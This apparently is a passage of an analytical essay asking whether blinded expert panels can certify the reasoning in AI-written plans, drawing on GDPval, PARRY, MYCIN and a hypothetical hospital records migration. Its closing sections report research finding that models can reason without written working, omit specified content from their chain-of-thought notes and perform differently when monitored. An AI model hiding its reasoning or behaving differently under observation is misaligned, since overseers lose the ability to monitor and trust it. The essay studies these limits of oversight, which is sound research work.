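# Can blinded expert panels certify the reasoning quality of AI-generated plans?

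## What a blinded panel does, and the argument that rests on it

Expert review is the usual way to judge work that has no single right answer. Journals send papers to referees, and funding agencies send proposals to committees. AI developers now use the same method on their models' output. People with experience in an occupation compare a document written by an AI system with one written by a professional, without knowing which is which. The models' results in these comparisons have improved quickly. This can lead readers to infer that, because experts rate the documents as highly as their colleagues' work, the reasoning in them is sound and people can rely on them.

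A plan is a document that sets out the steps for reaching a goal, their order, who will carry them out and with what resources, and usually some of the reasons. Examples include research protocols, nursing care plans and schedules for replacing a company's software. A panel is a group of people qualified in a field who judge plans from that field. Often each member works alone and the researchers combine the answers. Blinding means hiding from the judges who or what wrote each plan.

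Blinding removes prejudice for or against a known author. A manager who distrusts AI might otherwise mark down a plan because it came from a chatbot, and a famous consultancy's name might earn a plan the benefit of the doubt. Once the names are removed, any remaining difference in the ratings has to come from the documents themselves, including any clues they contain about the author. This helps, but it doesn't give judges more knowledge or time, or make them less easily swayed by tidy formatting.

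### Three verdicts

What a panel's answer means depends on the question it was asked. If judges are asked which plans the AI wrote and do no better than chance, the result is an indistinguishability verdict. If they are asked which plan is better, the result is a preference verdict, which can be a tie. If they are asked whether a plan meets a stated minimum, such as being fit for a hospital to use as it stands, the result is an acceptability verdict.

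Judging which plan the AI wrote, which plan is better, and whether a plan is usable are separate tasks, and the answers can differ. An expert may recognise the AI's plan from its phrasing and prefer it anyway. A plan can lose to an excellent rival and still be usable, or beat a poor rival and be useless. The easiest mistake is to treat a preference rate near 50% as evidence that judges can't tell which plan is the AI's. Judges who pick the AI's plan half the time think the plans are about equally good, but they may still know which is which.

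### GDPval

The model case is GDPval, a test from the AI company OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. Other experts then reviewed each task an average of five times.

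The deliverables mentioned in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) include nursing care plans, but also legal briefs and engineering blueprints, which are not plans. The occupations include project management specialists, computer and information systems managers, and medical and health services managers, who all write plans as part of their jobs. In one published task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard operating procedure for booking members' lodgings, which is a modest kind of plan.

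Human experts graded a subset of 220 tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote a justification. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the paper's cost analysis lists 109 minutes for a grader's first review of a task. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three graders assessed each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because some models have recognisable styles, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Even so, this evaluation was far more careful than most evaluations of AI writing.

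Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the study. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. Models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. They promised files but did not supply them, or they ignored the reference data. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

GDPval is a preference study, but it contains a small acceptability study. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic (a wrong diagnosis, say, or advice to commit fraud). In another 23%, the new grader, unlike the first, preferred the model's work. So a losing deliverable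 was often good enough. However, the follow-up covered only losing deliverables, so its figures would not include a winner with a serious hidden fault.

These results are from 2025, and the 47.6% is badly out of date. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74% wins and ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which appear to be the most recent wins-or-ties figures against professionals' work. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a different measure, GDPval-AA. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September without a GDPval result, as the news site EconoTimes pointed out in an October article on the model's reasoning-test scores.

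GDPval-AA, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models head to head and converts the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. In late November 2026, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

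According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in June used three AI models as judges and placed human experts' work at about 1,000. OpenAI reported 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol on that version. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means the judges would choose the model's deliverable over the professional's nearly 99 times in 100. This result reflects the preferences of AI judges and should not be treated as the verdict of a human panel.

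### The case for panels

The developers' case for human panels starts from the fact that open-ended work has no answer key. A sum can be checked against the right answer and a computer program can be run against its tests, but there may be many good ways to reorganise a clinic, and no list of correct answers will separate them from the bad ones. Patwardhan and colleagues made expert comparison their main measure because the tasks were too complex to grade automatically. They also trained an automated grader, but they say it is not a full substitute for the experts.

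Experts also hold standards that nobody has written down, which a panel can apply and a checklist cannot. A senior nurse can often see that a care plan is wrong for a patient before she can name the rule it breaks. GDPval's task writers produced detailed scoring rubrics, but the headline figures are based on which document graders preferred when they compared two side by side. Those graders weighed structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

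A panel is also faster than the surest test of a plan, which is to carry it out. It can judge a five-year research programme within a month, while the programme's results take five years. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly argue that new technologies can take decades to spread through the economy, so adoption figures come too late to show what a model can already do.

There is some evidence against the worry that judges simply reward polish. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) compared two rankings of the same models in cases where a right answer exists, one from pairwise comparisons and one from accuracy, and found that they agreed strongly. This is probably the best support the case has, and it should sway anyone who thinks preferences reflect only polish. But a ranking of models averages over many comparisons, so individual mistakes can cancel out, which can't happen when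 a hospital adopts a single plan.

Evidence from actual use is weaker. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in business use of the company's strongest models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 types of department. With 19 data points, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time if there were no connection. People may also use a tool more even if its plans are no sounder.

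### A plan with a gap

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. The plan reads well. It has a pilot on one ward, a training schedule, a budget, a table of risks and a weekend set aside for the switch, and each choice is sensibly explained. But it includes no check of which other systems depend on the old one.

In this hospital, the laboratory sends test results to the old system, and the pharmacy's software looks up allergies there. On the Monday after the switch, new results still go to the old system, which no doctor opens. The pharmacy still checks prescriptions against the old system's allergy list, which stopped updating on Friday.

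Every sentence in that plan could be true, so a reviewer who checks it line by line may not find a mistake. The plan's reasoning is incomplete because it leaves out a check, dependency, alternative or justification that a sound plan needs.

### The argument from the panel to the certificate

The argument that would take a panel's verdict all the way to reliance on the plans has four premises:

1. Blinded experts cannot tell the AI system's plans from experts' plans, or they prefer the AI system's.

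2. Had reasoning been missing, they would have noticed.

3. Experts' own plans are a good enough standard.

4. Plans that pass will work, including those nobody reviewed.

Conclusion: it is reasonable to certify the system's plans.

A certificate states that a system's plans meet a given standard within a given scope, and its purpose is to let people rely on that statement instead of reviewing the plans. Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a way to track what models can do, not as a basis for certification. Their main estimates of time saved assume that an expert reads every deliverable and redoes the bad ones.

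Those estimates show why somebody would want a certificate. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of the graded tasks. GPT-5 was 90 times faster if nobody checked its work. With one attempt, a 109-minute review and a human redoing the failures, it was only 1.12 times faster. A better model can only help so much, because the review takes just as long. By the paper's formula, a model that always won and worked at GPT-5's speed would still make the work only about 3.6 times faster. Nearly all the remaining saving would come from not reading the plans, so there is considerable commercial pressure to accept premises 2 to 4.

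Premise 1 is the only one that a study like GDPval tests directly. Based on the 2026 figures, its "prefer" form looks true for a wide range of well-specified office work. The hospital's plan could satisfy it too, since a panel of health services managers might choose that plan over a consultant's for its clearer timetable.

Premise 2 is the step from the document to the reasoning behind it, and a win rate cannot support that step. A grader who overlooked a gap may give the same ranking as one who had no gap to find. The reasons GDPval's graders gave for rejecting work mostly concern things the request had spelled out, such as a missing file or the wrong format, which a grader can check against the instructions. But nobody had told the author of the hospital plan to list the connected systems, so the panel would have to think of that unprompted.

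Premise 3 is needed because the first verdict is relative. If the consultant also forgot the laboratory and the pharmacy, the two plans tie, but the tie doesn't show whether either is safe. An acceptability verdict avoids this problem because the panel measures the plan against a stated minimum rather than a colleague's plan. This works only if whoever wrote the minimum thought to include dependencies.

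Premise 4 combines two claims, that a plan which satisfies readers will also work in practice and that plans the panel never saw resemble the ones it did. GDPval gives some reason for caution about both. Its requests supply the full context and allow one attempt, and its estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in a hospital may be most of the cost. Win rates were also highest on tasks under two hours and fell as tasks got longer.

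Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, and had particular trouble working out the context for itself. Its successors may well cope better, but the hospital plan showed the same weakness. Somebody in a real hospital has to realise that a list of the connected systems is needed, while a GDPval request would probably have included that list.

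## What it shows when experts cannot tell two plans apart

Premise 1 of the argument can be true in two ways. Experts may prefer the AI system's plans, which is what GDPval measures, or they may be unable to tell them apart from plans written by experts. The second often rests on weaker evidence, although it sounds stronger because it suggests that nothing important separates the two sets of plans.

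The idea is a specialised version of the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If judges do no better than chance, the machine passes. In the expert version, the judge is a specialist and the conversation stays within their field, on the theory that experts are harder to fool about their own subject.

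### PARRY

In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient in a typed interview. PARRY scanned each question for signs of malevolence, such as insults or threats, and adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. It then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences.

In the study reported in Colby and Hilf (1972), *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one was a program. The researchers then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Psychiatrists might not know what a computer program sounds like, so the researchers also asked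 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if the judges did the interviewing themselves, because its grasp of language was too limited. Someone reading a transcript can't ask the follow-up question that would expose the program, and someone reading a plan is limited in much the same way. The human sample was also small. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) mentions only three patients, one of whom took part six times.

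As a check, the group then built RANDOM-PARRY, which chose among PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers sent the transcripts, paired with patients' transcripts, to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who said which one they thought was the machine, 34 (49%) were right. A program that ignored every question had done as well as PARRY, which was designed to respond to them. Colby concluded in *Validation* that if a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

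The same mailing asked the psychiatrists to rate the replies on particular qualities, and these ratings distinguished the random program from the patients. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) reports a mean bizarreness rating of 4.89 for the program and 2.38 for the patients. The program also scored significantly higher for thought disorder and for failing to understand the interviewer. In a separate, larger mailing, the ordinary PARRY differed significantly from the patients on seven of the twelve qualities.

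So the psychiatrists could see that something was wrong with the replies, but they didn't take it as a sign of a computer, probably because they expect some very ill patients to give odd answers. A reply that ignores the question lacks the reasoning that should connect the two, much as the hospital's plan lacks a check of which systems depend on the old one. Judges may notice that kind of gap when asked about it and still do no better than chance at telling whether a person or a computer wrote the text.

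Colby and Hilf therefore recommended asking for separate ratings instead of asking which one is the machine. Dam and Glomann recently asked about the content directly in *Evaluating AI-generated Research Plans*. Eight researchers assessed plans by ChatGPT and Gemini without knowing that an AI had written them, and the study reports elements missing from the plans.

### Feigenbaum's test and MYCIN

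Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field of expert systems, wanted to test how well a machine reasons rather than how much it knows about everyday life. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he proposed that a computer compete against a member of the US National Academies, with another member from the same field, such as astrophysics, as the judge. The judge may set problems and ask for explanations, as one would with a colleague. The contest is held in three fields, and the computer meets the challenge if one of the three judges can't reliably pick out the human.

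Live questioning improves on reading transcripts. A judge who could question the hospital plan's author might ask which systems read from the old records, and the answer would reveal the gap at once. But the pass mark is generous. Suppose judges could identify a machine in a long enough contest, but in a short one it has a 20% chance of escaping detection by each judge. Its chance of escaping at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Feigenbaum suggests repeating the game to improve the statistics, which would lower that figure.

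He also noticed that, paradoxically, a computer far more intelligent than any scientist would fail the test, because it would offer theories no human had reached and the judge would immediately recognise it as the computer. So similarity to an expert is a poor measure of quality once a machine can be better than the expert.

A blinded evaluation from 1979 avoided this problem by asking about the treatment and not about who proposed it. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes the evaluation of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. MYCIN had to choose drugs for acute meningitis before anyone had identified the organism that caused it. A doctor has to make this kind of short plan quickly and with incomplete information.

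*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a study in which eight specialists in managing meningitis judged the choices that MYCIN and nine human prescribers made for ten test cases. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists among the prescribers.

MYCIN did at least as well as the specialists, but the evaluators still objected to about a third of its choices and to even more of the specialists'. If judges had only been asked to tell MYCIN's choices from a professor's, they might have failed, and the hospital would not have learned how often its own experts disapproved of both.

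### "Can't tell" in the emergency room

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, is the most prominent recent study to ask doctors about authorship. It used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's stay, two attending physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists against the true diagnosis without knowing who had written them. At triage, when doctors know least, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians.

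The scorers also guessed whether each list came from a human or an AI, with "Can't tell" as an option. One scorer answered "Can't tell" 83.6% of the time and was right 15.2% of the time. The other answered "Can't tell" 94.4% of the time and was right 3.1% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues describe the blinding as successful.

The first scorer's figures suggest otherwise. They appear to be shares of all the judgements, since the two percentages add up to nearly 100. If so, this physician guessed on only 16.4% of the lists and was right about 93% of the time. Over roughly 900 lists, that would be about 150 guesses and 139 correct ones, too many to be luck. If 15.2% were instead the share of guesses that were right, the physician would have been wrong far more often than chance can explain, which would also require a visible difference between the lists. The second scorer made about 50 guesses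 and got just over half of them right.

About one list in six therefore seems to have contained something that revealed its author to one of the two scorers. The other lists may also have contained clues, because a physician who leans slightly towards "AI" may still answer "can't tell". Researchers who want to know whether judges can detect a difference should make them guess every time, and perhaps ask separately how sure they are.

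This does little to weaken the study's main result, because o1's score depends on the true diagnosis, not on whether anybody mistook it for a doctor. But the result is narrower than some of the publicity. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. A list of five diagnoses also gives a judge very little reasoning to assess.

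### Why a null result needs a margin

When researchers look for a difference and don't find one, they have a null result. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose the hospital shows a panel 20 pairs of plans, each with one by an AI system and one by a consultant, and the panel picks out the AI's plan 11 times. That result fits a true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 77%, using the usual 95% interval. The panel may be guessing, or it may be able to spot the AI's plan three times out of four, so the hospital can't conclude that experts are unable to tell the difference.

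The PARRY results were better than this, but not by much. Colby and Hilf gave an interval of 35.9% to 66.5% for the psychiatrists, so they could not rule out that nearly two in three psychiatrists would identify the program. In their 1973 report, they took "some comfort" from the failure to find a difference, but a smaller study would have been even more likely to fail to find one.

The remedy is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, which statisticians call the equivalence margin, and then collect enough judgements to rule out a difference that large. The hospital might decide that a success rate below 60% is close enough to guessing. It then assumes that the true rate is 60% or more unless the data show otherwise. An ordinary test assumes instead that the judges are guessing, so a study can appear to support that conclusion just because it is too small to disprove it.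 With an equivalence margin, a small study usually can't show that the judges are close to guessing.

Ruling out 60% takes about 155 judgements. This allows a 5% risk of wrongly ruling it out, and gives an 80% chance of success if the judges really are guessing. The calculation is:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 155

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a single fifty-fifty guess, and the 0.10 is the distance from 50% to the margin. With 155 judgements, the hospital could rule out 60% only if the panel was right at most 82 times. Halving the distance quadruples the number of judgements needed, so a margin of 55% would take about 620.

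A success rate far below 50% also matters, because judges who are nearly always wrong can tell the plans apart but have swapped the labels. Ruling out success rates of both 40% and 60% takes about 214 judgements.

These figures also assume that the judgements are independent, which they rarely are. If ten people read the same 16 pairs of plans, one revealing phrase can affect ten answers. Colby and Hilf's respondents all judged interviews from the same small set, so even their modest totals overstate how much independent evidence they had. The average may also hide a single judge who is good at telling the plans apart.

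Even with a bigger sample, the margin in this example would only limit how often judges recognise the author, but the hospital wants to know how often a plan lacks something important. A margin on the share of plans with a serious gap would be more useful, but using it would require somebody to find those gaps.

### What a pass is worth

How much should a pass change anybody's mind? That depends on how often sound plans pass compared with flawed ones:

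value of a pass = (chance that a sound plan passes) / (chance that a flawed plan passes)

This is a likelihood ratio. Multiplying your initial odds by it gives your updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves your belief unchanged, even if the pass sounds impressive.

Suppose that a plan passes if the panel takes it for an expert's, that 95% of sound plans pass and that 85% of flawed ones do. Suppose also that 70% of the system's plans are sound. Out of 1,000 plans, the results would be:

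| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Flawed | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| All plans | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Of the 920 plans that pass, 665 (about 72%) are sound, so a pass raises the hospital's confidence in a plan only from 70% to 72%. A failure is more informative, since only 35 of the 80 plans that fail (44%) are sound. A panel like this is of some use for filtering out suspicious plans but provides almost no basis for a certificate.

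For a pass to raise the hospital's confidence from 70% to 95%, flawed plans would have to pass no more than about 12% of the time. Most studies can't show whether their judges meet that limit, because they measure how often the AI's plans pass but don't establish which of them are flawed. Measuring how often flawed plans pass requires plans with known defects, which trials with seeded flaws provide.

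With RANDOM-PARRY, researchers did test a program they knew to be bad, which is rare. Judges mistook PARRY for the patient in 20 of 41 replies (49%) and RANDOM-PARRY in 35 of 69 (51%). If we treat PARRY as the sound program and RANDOM-PARRY as the flawed one, the ratio of the two rates is about 0.96. The difference from 1 is well within chance, so a psychiatrist's failure to identify the program was essentially no evidence that its replies made sense.

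PARRY is an extreme example because its judges expected strange answers, whereas a health services manager expects a plan to be coherent. A panel would reject a plan made of random sentences. But the flaws that matter in a plan are usually much less obvious, and an omission may give no clue about the author.

### Other reasons for a tie

Even a large and careful study can end in a tie for reasons that have little to do with how good the AI plans are. The judges may lack the knowledge or time to see the difference. The experts' plans may have little substance and be easy to match. Or the researchers may have put every plan into the same format and removed the parts that would have differed.

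A study from the Kavli Institute for the Physics and Mathematics of the Universe (IPMU) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues started with eight research projects that specialists had conceived. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a one-page plan. The mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four faculty members or senior postdocs, all co-authors of the paper, read the 32 plans blind and scored each from 1 to 5 on its structure, methods, resources and feasibility.

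The human and AI plans nearly tied, with average scores of 3.52 and 3.51. Liu and colleagues draw the fair but limited conclusion that human reviewers consider the models' short plans comparable to those of human researchers.

The average scores were level even though the reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, because some of the other human plans were weak. The weakest, for a project on gravitational waves, scored only 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. This is partly arithmetic, since the lead is the AI score minus the human score. Still, the tie depends partly on how much effort a few busy researchers put into a page of text.

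The judges and the format could also have contributed. The reviewers resembled a typical grant panel, so they did not necessarily specialise in the topic of each plan, and they often disagreed. The template allowed at most five steps and fewer than 300 words for the methods. These limits are sensible if four people have to read 32 plans, but they leave little room for the checks, alternatives and justifications that might distinguish a careful planner from a careless one. A summary that short could easily omit the hospital plan's list of connected systems, even if its author had made one.

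Good AI plans are still a plausible explanation for the tie, but the tie alone can't show which explanation is right. Adding a few plans of known quality would help. If the panel also scored an excellent plan and a deliberately damaged one at about 3.5, readers would know that the tie reflected the judges or the format. If the panel clearly separated those two, the tie between the AI's plans and the researchers' would be much stronger evidence that the AI's plans were good.

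### Spotting the author when the plans are equally good

Plans that judges can identify as AI-generated are not necessarily worse. The Kavli reviewers gave the AI and human plans almost identical scores, yet correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. I give the two figures separately because three-quarters of the plans came from AI, so a reviewer who always answered "AI" would have been right 75% of the time overall. Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

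They managed this even though Liu and colleagues tried to hide who wrote each plan by giving every plan the same format and having ChatGPT correct the grammar and spelling of the human ones. Reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean" or had no citations, and took references to particular papers, the word "we" and informal jargon such as "blobs" as signs of a human. One reviewer guessed "AI" only because they had already picked two humans.

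Some of these clues, such as the absence of the word "blobs", have nothing to do with reasoning. Others, such as unrealistic timelines or methods irrelevant to the project, do concern quality. Researchers therefore need to ask how judges identified the AI's plans. If the judges relied on punctuation, the plans may still be as good as the experts', but an impossible timeline is a fault in a plan whoever wrote it.

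GDPval's blinding was incomplete because the style of the work could reveal which model produced it, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They removed the models' names from the files but did not alter the work itself. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The leaks could have let graders' distrust or admiration of AI back into the ratings, though they don't show that the models' work was worse. Asking graders to guess the author after each rating, and to give a reason, would at least show how often such bias was possible. Rewriting everything in one style would hide more clues to authorship, but the rewriter might also repair a gap or remove a useful detail.

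The Kavli team also gave the 32 plans to AI reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both identified every author correctly. They used much the same clues as the human reviewers but applied them consistently. The plans therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups completely, and the humans missed some of it. If the four humans had done no better than chance, someone might have wrongly reported that the plans were indistinguishable.

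The AI reviewers also scored the AI plans much higher than the human ones. Claude gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, while ChatGPT gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Liu and colleagues call this a bias in favour of AI writing. The gap remained when an AI reviewer scored all the plans before guessing who wrote them, so guessing authorship first does not explain it. But nobody had carried out the 32 plans to see which ones worked, so it's also possible that the AI reviewers detected merits that the humans missed.

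## What counts as the reasoning in a plan

Premise 2 is that experts would have noticed if reasoning had been missing. To test it, we need to know what they would be looking for, because people use "the reasoning in a plan" to mean three different things.

A plan's "reasoning" may mean its justification, which is whether the facts support the steps and whether the steps together are enough to reach the goal. The relevant facts are those of the actual hospital, including any the plan's author didn't know. "Reasoning" may also mean the rationale, the reasons written in or beside the plan, which a reader can assess as an argument. Or it may mean the process that produced the plan, which is sound if it responds to the facts that matter in each case and so tends to produce justified plans.

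The hospital's plan for moving its patient records could be good in one of these respects and bad in another:

| How the plan came about | Steps justified? | Good rationale? | Sound process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system asked which software uses the old records, but the IT department's list left out the pharmacy. The plan explains every step well. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system copied a template that happens to include a check of connected software. The only reason given is "best practice". | Yes | No | No |
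| The system compared admissions across the week and chose the weekend for the switch, but the plan gives only "convenience" as the reason. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The system chose the weekend because most such plans do, then added a correct explanation about low admissions. | Yes | Yes | No |

Reasoning can be missing from a plan's steps, its rationale, or its author's thinking. If the steps leave out the check of connected software, patients may come to harm. If the author made the check but didn't mention it, only the rationale is incomplete. If nobody thought about connections but the template covered them, the plan is fine this time.

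Engineers who evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as write about them, draw similar distinctions. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) score the quality of an agent's plan separately from whether each step follows from what came before and whether the agent's actions follow the plan. An agent can stick strictly to a plan that doesn't solve the user's problem. They could not score plans in two of their three datasets because the agents' records did not contain any.

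### Block's machine

Does the process matter if the plan is good? In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on.

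This machine would give a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, whereas PARRY would have failed under live questioning. Yet Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system.

His other example is a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play. Similarly, if an AI system returned a good consultant's old plan with the names changed, a panel could admire the plan's reasoning, but that reasoning would be the consultant's.

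Block allows that an intelligent system may work differently from people. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their psychology differed from ours. His argument excludes only certain processes, such as pure lookup. An AI system may therefore plan in a way that is sound but seems strange to a human expert.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the concept of intelligence means. This is his reply to the obvious objection that nobody could build it. He supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

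### Whether the origin of a sound plan matters

A hospital manager could fairly answer that she isn't buying intelligence, and that if the plan moves the records safely, she has no reason to care whether it came from careful thought, a template or a giant table. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held a related view about language. He thought that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we credit a human, even if its mechanisms were entirely different.

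The manager seems to be right about a single plan that somebody has checked against the facts, because a sound plan is still worth using even if its author found it in a drawer.

A certificate covers plans that nobody has checked. To rely on those plans, a hospital has to predict what the system will do, and the way the system produced its earlier plans is evidence about that. Suppose two AI systems each write plans for 20 hospitals. The first finds out which software uses the old patient records, while the second always lists the laboratory and the pharmacy. At hospitals where only those two are connected, the systems' plans may be identical word for word. At a hospital whose dialysis machines also send data to the old records, only the first system will include them.

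If one hospital in 20 has such an unusual connection, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that a sample of 20 contains none. The panel then could not tell the careful system from the careless one. A larger sample helps, but it takes 59 hospitals to have a 95% chance of including even one unusual case, and the panel would still have to spot the omission. That weakens the case for using a larger sample instead of asking about the process, as someone who agrees with the manager might suggest.

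Block's imaginary machine would not have this problem, because its programmers prepared a sensible answer to everything. Real systems can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ answers. Block could ignore this limit because his point was conceptual, but for a hospital it is the main reason to care about process. Any real shortcut fails in some cases, and the hospital can't identify those cases by looking at the plans the system gets right.

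The hospital can accept this without siding with Block against Dummett. As Block reads him, Dummett cares about potential as well as actual behaviour, and a panel sees only a sample of the actual behaviour.

### Whether written reasons reveal the process

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of working notes in ordinary language, before they give a final answer. These notes appear to show how the model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that people could monitor the notes for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that such monitoring might not remain possible.

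A panel usually has less evidence of the model's reasoning than someone reading those notes, because it sees only the finished document. The reasons given there are part of what the model wrote to satisfy the request. If the notes are an incomplete guide to what produced an answer, the rationale in a plan probably is too.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in the notes, which the company found reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* was more pessimistic. It reported that models with better initial training on text could reason better without written steps, and that later training, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could increase its control over the notes. OpenAI's researchers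 call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect the notes to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in December. Its announcement, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers anticipated.

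凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed problems of at most about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their notes when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

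These findings show that a model can do substantial reasoning correctly without leaving a written trace, though they don't show that models' explanations are usually false. A careful process may therefore produce a plan with a thin rationale, and even a long rationale may omit what determined the choice. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. If that happened with plans, the ones a panel reviewed might not resemble the rest.

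A more direct way to learn what written reasoning does is to replace it and see what changes. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) did this in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, using image generators that write a planning passage before they draw. On a scale from 0 to 2, one generator's pictures averaged 0.87 with no passage and 1.27 with its own passage of about 131 words. They averaged 1.24 when the researchers replaced that passage with a sentence of about 30 words from an unrelated language model. Meaningless filler of the same length as the original passage did not improve the pictures.

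Xu and his co-authors conclude that the generator uses the passage as a description of what to draw rather than as a plan to carry out. They don't claim that reasoning is unnecessary, and their finding may not apply to systems that write plans as text, since an image generator has to turn words into pictures. Still, most people who read the 131-word passage would have assumed that its details mattered, and a closer reading would not have corrected them.

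### Whether agents follow the plans they write

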